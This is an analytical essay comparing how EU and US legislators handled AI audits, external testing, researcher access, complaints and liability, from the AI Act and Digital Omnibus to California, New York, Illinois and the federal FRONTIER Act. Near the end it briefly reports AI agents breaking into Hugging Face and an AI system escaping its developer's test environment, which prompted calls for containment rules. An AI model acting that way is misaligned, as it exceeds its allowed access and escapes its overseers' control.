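Parliament also wanted independent experts to help evaluate "foundation models", its term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and that heavy duties would hold back European developers. Under the compromise reached in December, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but external testing appears only in a recital, as an alternative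 to internal testing. Recitals explain the law and create no duties by themselves.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

External testing returned in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Their first draft, in November 2024, called for independent testing before the release of a model with systemic risk. Google and CCIA Europe, a trade association of large technology companies, objected that the drafts went beyond the Act. This legal objection was reasonable, because a code that explains a law should not add duties that legislators left out. But the Act requires developers to evaluate their models properly, and the drafters could argue that for the most dangerous models this includes external testing.

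The third draft, in March 2025, kept external assessment but exempted developers whose model was as safe as an existing one or who could not find a qualified assessor. The final Code keeps both exceptions. It also narrows the external assessors' role from assessing systemic risks, partly by testing the model, to testing alone, and leaves the developer to judge the risks.

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society had much less access. The testing requirement survived, so the developers' influence had limits. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

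### Researcher access in the Digital Services Act

On researcher access, negotiators of the Digital Services Act mainly disagreed about who could apply and whether a company could refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

In December 2020 the Commission proposed giving access to platforms' non-public data only to researchers at academic institutions with a record of expertise in the subject. Nonprofits objected that they had done some of the best-known research on platforms. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, ended a study of Instagram in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook. Supporters of strict limits could point to the Cambridge Analytica case, in which an academic had passed on Facebook users' data.

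Parliament voted in January 2022 to include nonprofits in data access, and the April compromise partly adopted that position. Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation, which can be a nonprofit that does scientific research as part of its public-interest mission. Applicants no longer need a record of expertise. Other nonprofits can use only the separate route to public data.

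Platforms argued that their ranking systems were valuable partly because competitors could not see them. Researchers feared that companies would call almost any useful data a trade secret. Parliament voted to remove trade secrets from the grounds for objecting to a data request, but the final Act kept them. A company that objects must propose another way to provide the data, and under a recital, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. A trade secret is therefore mainly a reason to change how researchers see the data, which is closer to the researchers' position than the article alone suggests.

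Legislators did not create a similar right in the AI Act. The 2021 proposal gave authorities access to companies' documents and the public a database of high-risk systems, but researchers got no access of their own. The European Parliament's summary of its 2023 position includes a right to complain and a right to an explanation, but nothing comparable for researchers. Parliament did want to classify the recommendation systems of major social media platforms as high-risk, but vetted researchers could already get access to these under the Digital Services Act. The closest equivalent for AI models is the safe harbour in the voluntary Code of Practice.

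### Complaints and representative actions

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave people harmed by AI no right to complain. The Commission expected good records and strong supervision to help these people use remedies in other laws. In November 2021, more than 110 civil society organisations asked for rights that people could use under the AI Act itself.

Parliament based its complaints procedure on EU data protection law. Anyone affected by an AI system could complain to a national authority. According to bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*, they could also go to court if the authority did not handle the complaint or failed to report on its progress within three months. The Council preferred the product safety law approach, in which a complaint gives the authority information but does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

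The final Act mostly follows the Council. Suppose a hiring program in Lyon rejects an applicant who suspects that the program's maker has broken the Act. Under Parliament's version, the applicant could have sued the authority after three months of silence. The final version lets the applicant complain but sets no deadline for an answer, so any challenge would depend on French administrative law. Negotiators justified this by noting that EU and national law already provided effective remedies. The final version is broader in one respect, because a person or organisation can complain without having been affected. A trade union could therefore complain about the program even if none of its members had applied for the job.

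Negotiators kept the right to an explanation that Parliament had proposed. It lets people ask an organisation how a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that seriously affected them. The answer could help them find grounds for a lawsuit, but the right does not entitle them to compensation.

Parliament also added the AI Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, and this became Article 110. Consumer organisations supported the change because one faulty system can harm many people in the same way. Businesses generally object that representative actions expose them to a fine and a lawsuit over the same conduct. But the legal change was small, because the directive already had a procedure, a list of qualified entities and rules on funding.

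### The withdrawn liability directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages under national laws on negligence and other faults. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, though the company could have rebutted this presumption. The proposal would also have extended the Representative Actions Directive to these claims.

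Industry associations argued that the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act already did enough, and that a third law would create confusion before anyone knew how the first two worked. The member of Parliament who drafted the consumer protection committee's opinion also called the proposal premature. Supporters replied that the Product Liability Directive excludes many harms, including discrimination and purely financial loss. A person who lost a job because of a biased program would usually need to prove fault under national law, often without seeing how the program worked.

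The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state would have implemented it differently. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies and leaving victims with 27 different national systems.

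The announcement came on the same day that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. The timing is weak evidence of American pressure, since the Commission must have prepared its programme earlier. Disagreement among legislators is enough to explain the decision, although lobbying may have contributed to that disagreement.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

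By mid-2025, the official standards for high-risk AI were late, and many countries had not appointed authorities. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. In July, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission at first refused.

In November the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk rules would start once standards and other guidance were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Commission estimated that its amendments to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million. More than 120 civil society organisations had opposed the wider package of digital reforms, arguing that "simplification" would weaken people's rights. They also objected to delay because people would already be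 using the systems.

Parliament's amendments followed on 26 March (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In May, negotiators agreed to replace the flexible start with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The fixed dates gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

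#### Audits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, keeps outside assessment for the same main categories but postpones it. It also requires the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, which rules for AI in regulated products it can limit because product law already offers equal protection. Such limits could spare companies from proving the same thing twice, but they could also leave notified bodies with less to check under the AI Act, depending on what the Commission considers equal protection.

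The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That power might have extended the Code of Practice's external tests to developers that refused to sign, although its legal effect was uncertain. The reason given in the regulation is that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

For AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, the Omnibus treats the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and periodic audits as the first check. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. But according to a recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. By refusing, a company could make it harder for the AI Office to act on a damaging audit report.

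#### Public information and researcher access

The Omnibus reduced what researchers can learn from the public database and gave them no right to AI developers' data. If a company decides that its system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, it must register the system. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty because it considered the burden disproportionate. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the entry. The company must still identify the exception it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Without the summary, researchers can count how often companies use an exception but cannot easily tell whether they use it correctly.

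Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, also have less direct access to documents under the AI Act. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which can obtain the documents from the company. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

#### Redress

The Omnibus left the right to complain and Article 110 in place. It moved the date Article 110 starts to apply forward by six days, to 27 July 2026, apparently as a side effect of changing the dates for several other laws. It also added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, so a consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a company that breaks the ban and harms consumers.

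The delay to the high-risk rules matters more, because consumer organisations cannot sue over duties that do not yet apply. The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it probably has little use before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

| Instrument | Proposed | Adopted | Later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of high-risk systems before sale | Commission, 2021: mainly for regulated products and remote biometric identification | Similar scope, with more kinds of biometric system | Start postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
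| External tests of the most advanced models | Parliament, 2023: evaluation with independent experts | Tests before release under a voluntary Code, with two exceptions | Commission lost its power to give the Code general validity |
| Researcher access | Commission, 2020: platform data for academics | Platform data for research organisations, including some nonprofits | No equivalent added for AI developers |
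| Complaints | Parliament, 2023: a right to complain, and to sue an inactive authority | Anyone may complain, but with no special right to sue | AI Office may act on complaints about systems it supervises |
| Representative actions | Parliament, 2023: add the AI Act to the directive | Article 110 | Most high-risk duties unenforceable until December 2027 or later |
| Easier claims for damages | Commission, 2022: AI Liability Directive | Not adopted | Commission withdrew it in 2025 |

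### Explaining the pattern

Concern about the cost to small firms explains the lower assessment fees and the simplified paperwork, which the Omnibus extended to somewhat larger companies. It does not explain self-assessment, which is open to multinational banks as well as start-ups, or the exceptions in the Code of Practice, which covers only a few companies, most of them large. If legislators had mainly wanted to protect small firms, they could have required outside audits only above a certain size, as Illinois later did.

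The shortage of assessors is a better explanation for the limits on audits. The Commission gave this reason in 2021, before there was any delay to justify, and the shortage continued. But the law partly caused the shortage, because few organisations will train auditors for hiring software if no employer or developer has to use them. The shortage also doesn't explain what happened to researcher access or collective redress. One useful test of the explanation will be whether the Commission extends outside assessment to other areas once notified bodies have more capacity.

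Lobbying mattered to the timing of the Omnibus, since the Commission proposed a delay four months after rejecting companies' request for one. But by then the late standards had become harder to ignore, so it is difficult to say how much pressure contributed to the change. Industry also lost several disputes. Developers failed to get external testing removed from the Code, and businesses failed to keep the AI Act off the list of laws open to representative actions. The TÜV Association lobbied for more auditing and also failed.

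Much of the outcome depended on whether legislators had an existing legal model that they could easily copy. Notified bodies already assessed medical devices and lifts, so the AI Act could add requirements to their work. Representative actions needed only one new entry in the list of laws they cover. The liability directive would have changed how courts in 27 countries handle evidence, and it failed. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offered a model for researcher access from 2022, but it relied on designated platforms and regulators with experience of them. The AI Act would have needed its own rules on who qualified and which developers had to share data.

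Low visibility may have helped some changes pass. In December 2020 the Commission's internal review board rejected the first impact assessment for the AI Act, and it approved a substantially revised version in March 2021. For the Omnibus, the Commission prepared no impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description fits the single application form for notified bodies much better than a sixteen-month delay or the loss of the power over codes. However, Parliament and the Council noticed and stopped the plan to abolish registration.

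## How the three instruments fared in American negotiations

American lawmakers rejected or removed compulsory audits of AI developers in 2024 and 2025, but Illinois adopted them in 2026. All these bills called for periodic audits, and none would have required an auditor's approval to release a model. Outside researchers gained almost nothing from the negotiations. People harmed by AI can still sue under general laws, but only public officials can enforce the new state laws on frontier models.

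### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

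Technology companies lobbied hard over California's SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in late August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9.

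Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people would use the model in high-risk settings. This objection had little to do with audits. It is a good objection to a general AI law, since a small model that chooses hospital treatments can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements, but it is weaker against a law on catastrophic risks, which depend mainly on what a model can do.

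### Audits dropped in 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report recommended outside audits and supported safe harbours for researchers who test AI models. An earlier version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included yearly audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed them before the final votes in September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill that month. The law requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessments, but not to have an audit.

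New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement in 2025, although sources disagree about when. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes the change to amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* likewise listed audits among the requirements of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025.

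New York legislators removed the audit requirement from the state's AI safety bill before they voted on it, nine months before the governor's amendments became law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly compliance audit when it was introduced on 27 March 2025, but the amended version of 9 June does not. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) records amendments on 3 and 9 June and votes in both houses on 12 June.

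The governor did weaken other parts of the Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The first version of the bill had set that maximum at 5% of the cost of the computing power used to train the developer's frontier models, or $100 million if that cost was $2 billion.

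### Illinois adopts yearly audits

Illinois's SB 315 largely copied the California and New York laws but added a yearly compliance audit. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May 2026, and the House 110 to 0, according to The X Radio. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. According to MultiState, OpenAI described its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states pass nearly identical laws that together act as a national standard. This was a large change from OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, but the Illinois bill was also less demanding for developers. It did not ban the release of dangerous models, and its auditors would check whether a company complied with a framework the company had written.

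Other parts of the industry still objected. NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, told a House committee on 26 May that companies could not hire "non-existent auditors" to apply standards that nobody had written. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (2026), NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audits, or first commission a study of whether enough qualified auditors and technical standards could exist in time. It also warned that audit costs would take money from research and drive developers to other states.

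NetChoice was right that auditors had no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier models. The bill required them to follow such standards but provided no way to create them. NetChoice's warning that developers would leave is less convincing, because only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue need an audit, and moving a head office would not help a company that still wanted customers in Illinois. NetChoice also criticised a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" risk and a definition of child safety risk. In the version the Senate passed, neither was among the requirements that auditors would check (the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text).

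### California and the liability shield

California returned to auditing in 2026 with SB 813, on designating verifiers, and AB 1405, on registering auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Newsom signed both on 9 September. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

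The most disputed part of SB 813 was a liability shield that was later dropped. An early version would have given a developer an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a designated private body had certified its model. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the claimant proves everything else. For example, if the American developer of the model underlying Tansy had obtained certification, and the model injured a child by giving the wrong dose of fever medicine, the parents could have lost their claim even after proving that the model caused the injury.

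Supporters of the shield wanted to give developers a reason to join a voluntary certification scheme. Certification would presumably make developers more careful and prevent some accidents. But the burden would have fallen on families harmed by whatever the certifier had missed. The shield would also have attracted developers most strongly to the least demanding certifier. Legislators removed the shield, and under the final law an audit is only one piece of evidence that a court may consider.

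Developers do not need a liability shield as an incentive when audits are compulsory, which may be why neither Illinois nor the sponsors of the main federal bill offered them one. The federal bill would instead shield the verifiers. This is easier to justify, because a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a catastrophe costing billions of dollars and might refuse to assess the most dangerous models. But victims would have fewer defendants to sue if a verifier was careless.

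### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the draft's provisions on frontier models. The table compares the draft, as described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), with the text of the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives.

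| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by a licensed IVO | Twice a year, for all large frontier developers | At least every six months, for only the very largest |
| Compliance audit | Part of the IVO's work | Separate yearly audit for large developers |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk |
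| How long preemption lasts | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |
| How long the audit duties last | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The July bill therefore displaces fewer state laws than the June draft, but does so permanently. For example, a state could probably require developers to test new models for racial bias under the July bill but not under the June draft. The July bill also requires fewer companies to hire an IVO, because companies below its top tier need only the simpler compliance audit.

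Neither text provides for a pre-market audit. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to block releases.

#### Objections to the federal texts

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also listed labour unions and consumer advocates among the critics. Trahan had already faced significant criticism over preemption, Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

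The July bill addressed some of this criticism by displacing fewer state laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, other experts and civil society groups with improving it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it an imperfect but important first step. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for IVOs, described it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

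#### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an emergency order first and defend it in court later. Anthropic's bill would also have displaced some state laws. The company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

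In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the wait would come before this internal use, it could address dangers that a check before sale would miss.

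David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that leading companies will support rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This objection is weak against audits required only of the largest developers, although a growing start-up could face its first audit just as it began to compete with them. It is stronger against limits on training, because a company that already has the best model loses less from a rule that slows everyone down.

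#### The bill's progress in Congress

Subramanyam wanted the committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

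Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Who may sue

SB 1047, SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law leave it to the attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that breaks its safety duties. Private enforcement was weakened as the RAISE Act was revised. The first version did not say whether injured people could sue for a breach, but it let employees who suffered retaliation seek a court order and voided contract terms meant to let a developer escape liability under the Act. The June 2025 version dropped both provisions and stated that the Act created no private right of action. The 2026 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps that statement.

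There is a reasonable case for letting only the attorney general enforce a law about catastrophic risk. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing happens, no particular person has suffered a loss, and thousands of private lawsuits would achieve little. One attorney general can seek a penalty on everyone's behalf. However, if that official lacks experts or does not want to offend a large employer, nobody else can enforce the duty.

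Injured people can still sue under general laws, as in the cases over ChatGPT. The final RAISE Act states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A published report that a developer ignored its own framework could help claimants prove negligence, even though they cannot sue under the Act.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on attorneys general, although a state's case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation. The only new private claim is the narrow one against licensed verifiers for wilful misconduct. State laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force, so a family could still sue a developer for negligence.

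### Little for outside researchers

None of these bills gives outside researchers a right to a developer's data or a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans. California's experts had supported safe harbours, but legislators did not include them in SB 53. The law includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could help researchers who cannot afford to run large models. It does not require companies to let researchers examine commercial models.

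Several smaller provisions could still help. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare companies. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law let members of the public, including researchers, report serious safety incidents to the authorities, and the FRONTIER Act would too. In Illinois, a developer can share an unreleased model with outsiders, if the purpose is mainly research, without publishing the report that normally accompanies a release. This removes a possible reason to refuse researchers, but the developer still chooses who gets access.

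New York's 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act weakened its record-keeping requirement. The earlier version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would not have had to publish these records, but an investigator could have asked for them. The final Act requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

The FRONTIER Act could also make it harder for states to create a right of access later. It would prevent them from requiring developers to give outsiders access to models, weights or training data for assessing catastrophic risk. A state could probably still require access for research into racial bias, but it could not require access for research into whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

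### The case for and against preemption

Congress debated preemption long before the FRONTIER Act. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That proposal included almost no federal rules to replace the state laws. The 2026 texts include audits and other duties, which strengthens the argument for displacing the state versions.

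Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced models in one state and sell them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on where someone lives. Different state rules also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. For example, developers must report most critical safety incidents within 15 days in California but, from 2027, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Separate audits would be a larger problem. If ten states each required one, a developer might need ten reports on the same framework, and the few qualified auditors would spend much of their time repeating each other's work.

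The three existing laws are a less convincing example of this problem, because they are similar and only Illinois requires an audit. A company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. New York will also let developers meet its incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal rule. Without displacing state laws, Congress could encourage several governments to accept the same report.

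Opponents of preemption can point out that the states produced most of the ideas in the federal bill. Its compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, which might not exist if Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025. States can also correct a federal mistake, or act when Congress does not. A compromise would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, but companies would then lose the single standard that makes them willing to accept the minimum.

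The FRONTIER Act could also leave a gap in enforcement, because preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire their first auditor. If the next Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027, developers would not need a federal audit until July 2028, six months after the Illinois requirement was due to start. California might be unable to enforce its rules on frameworks in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

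The wording could also cause lawsuits. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed areas, but does not define "new". Illinois could argue that its audit requirement, enacted in July 2026, is not new because it predates the federal law. California's registration of auditors might survive because it places duties on auditors, and the bill displaces only duties on developers.

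States sometimes also override local laws. The Illinois law prevents cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The reasoning is similar to the federal sponsors', since a developer would find separate rules in Chicago and Springfield even harder to justify than separate rules in Illinois and New York.

### Why audits succeeded in 2026

Illinois legislators voted for audits in May, and the June federal draft included audits twice a year. Both came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot explain either. It may have helped the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as a reason for the bill, and Subramanyam wanted containment rules because of it. But the bill had not passed by December.

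Late start dates made audits easier to accept, but they explain little of the change. Developers in Illinois have about 19 months between the House vote and the start of the audit duty. SB 1047 would have given them about 16 months, and a draft of SB 53 would have given them more than four years. SB 53 lost its audit requirement despite having the longest delay of the three.

Voluntary participation better explains why California enacted its 2026 laws. Newsom could sign them without requiring any developer to hire an auditor, and the state could see whether a competent auditing profession develops before deciding whether to make audits mandatory. This cannot explain Illinois, where audits are compulsory.

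Support from AI companies fits the timing best. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the Illinois audits and the two California laws in 2026. Company support makes it harder for opponents to argue that a law will destroy the industry. But legislators may have won that support by requiring less of companies, so the support may be partly a result of the bills' contents. Anthropic also supported SB 53 in 2025, yet that bill became law without audits.

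Illinois also had an easier task than California had in 2024, because by 2026 California law already required the largest developers to publish frameworks. Adding an auditor to check those frameworks was a smaller step than creating the whole system at once, which probably made the companies more willing to agree.

The federal bills most plausibly came from a wish to displace state law. Obernolte, a Republican who wanted a single national standard, needed Democratic partners, and a bill that only removed state protections had little chance after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Federal audits gave Democrats something in return for preemption. If this explanation is right, Congress is unlikely to require audits without preemption, and further state laws will make companies more eager to accept audits in exchange for it.
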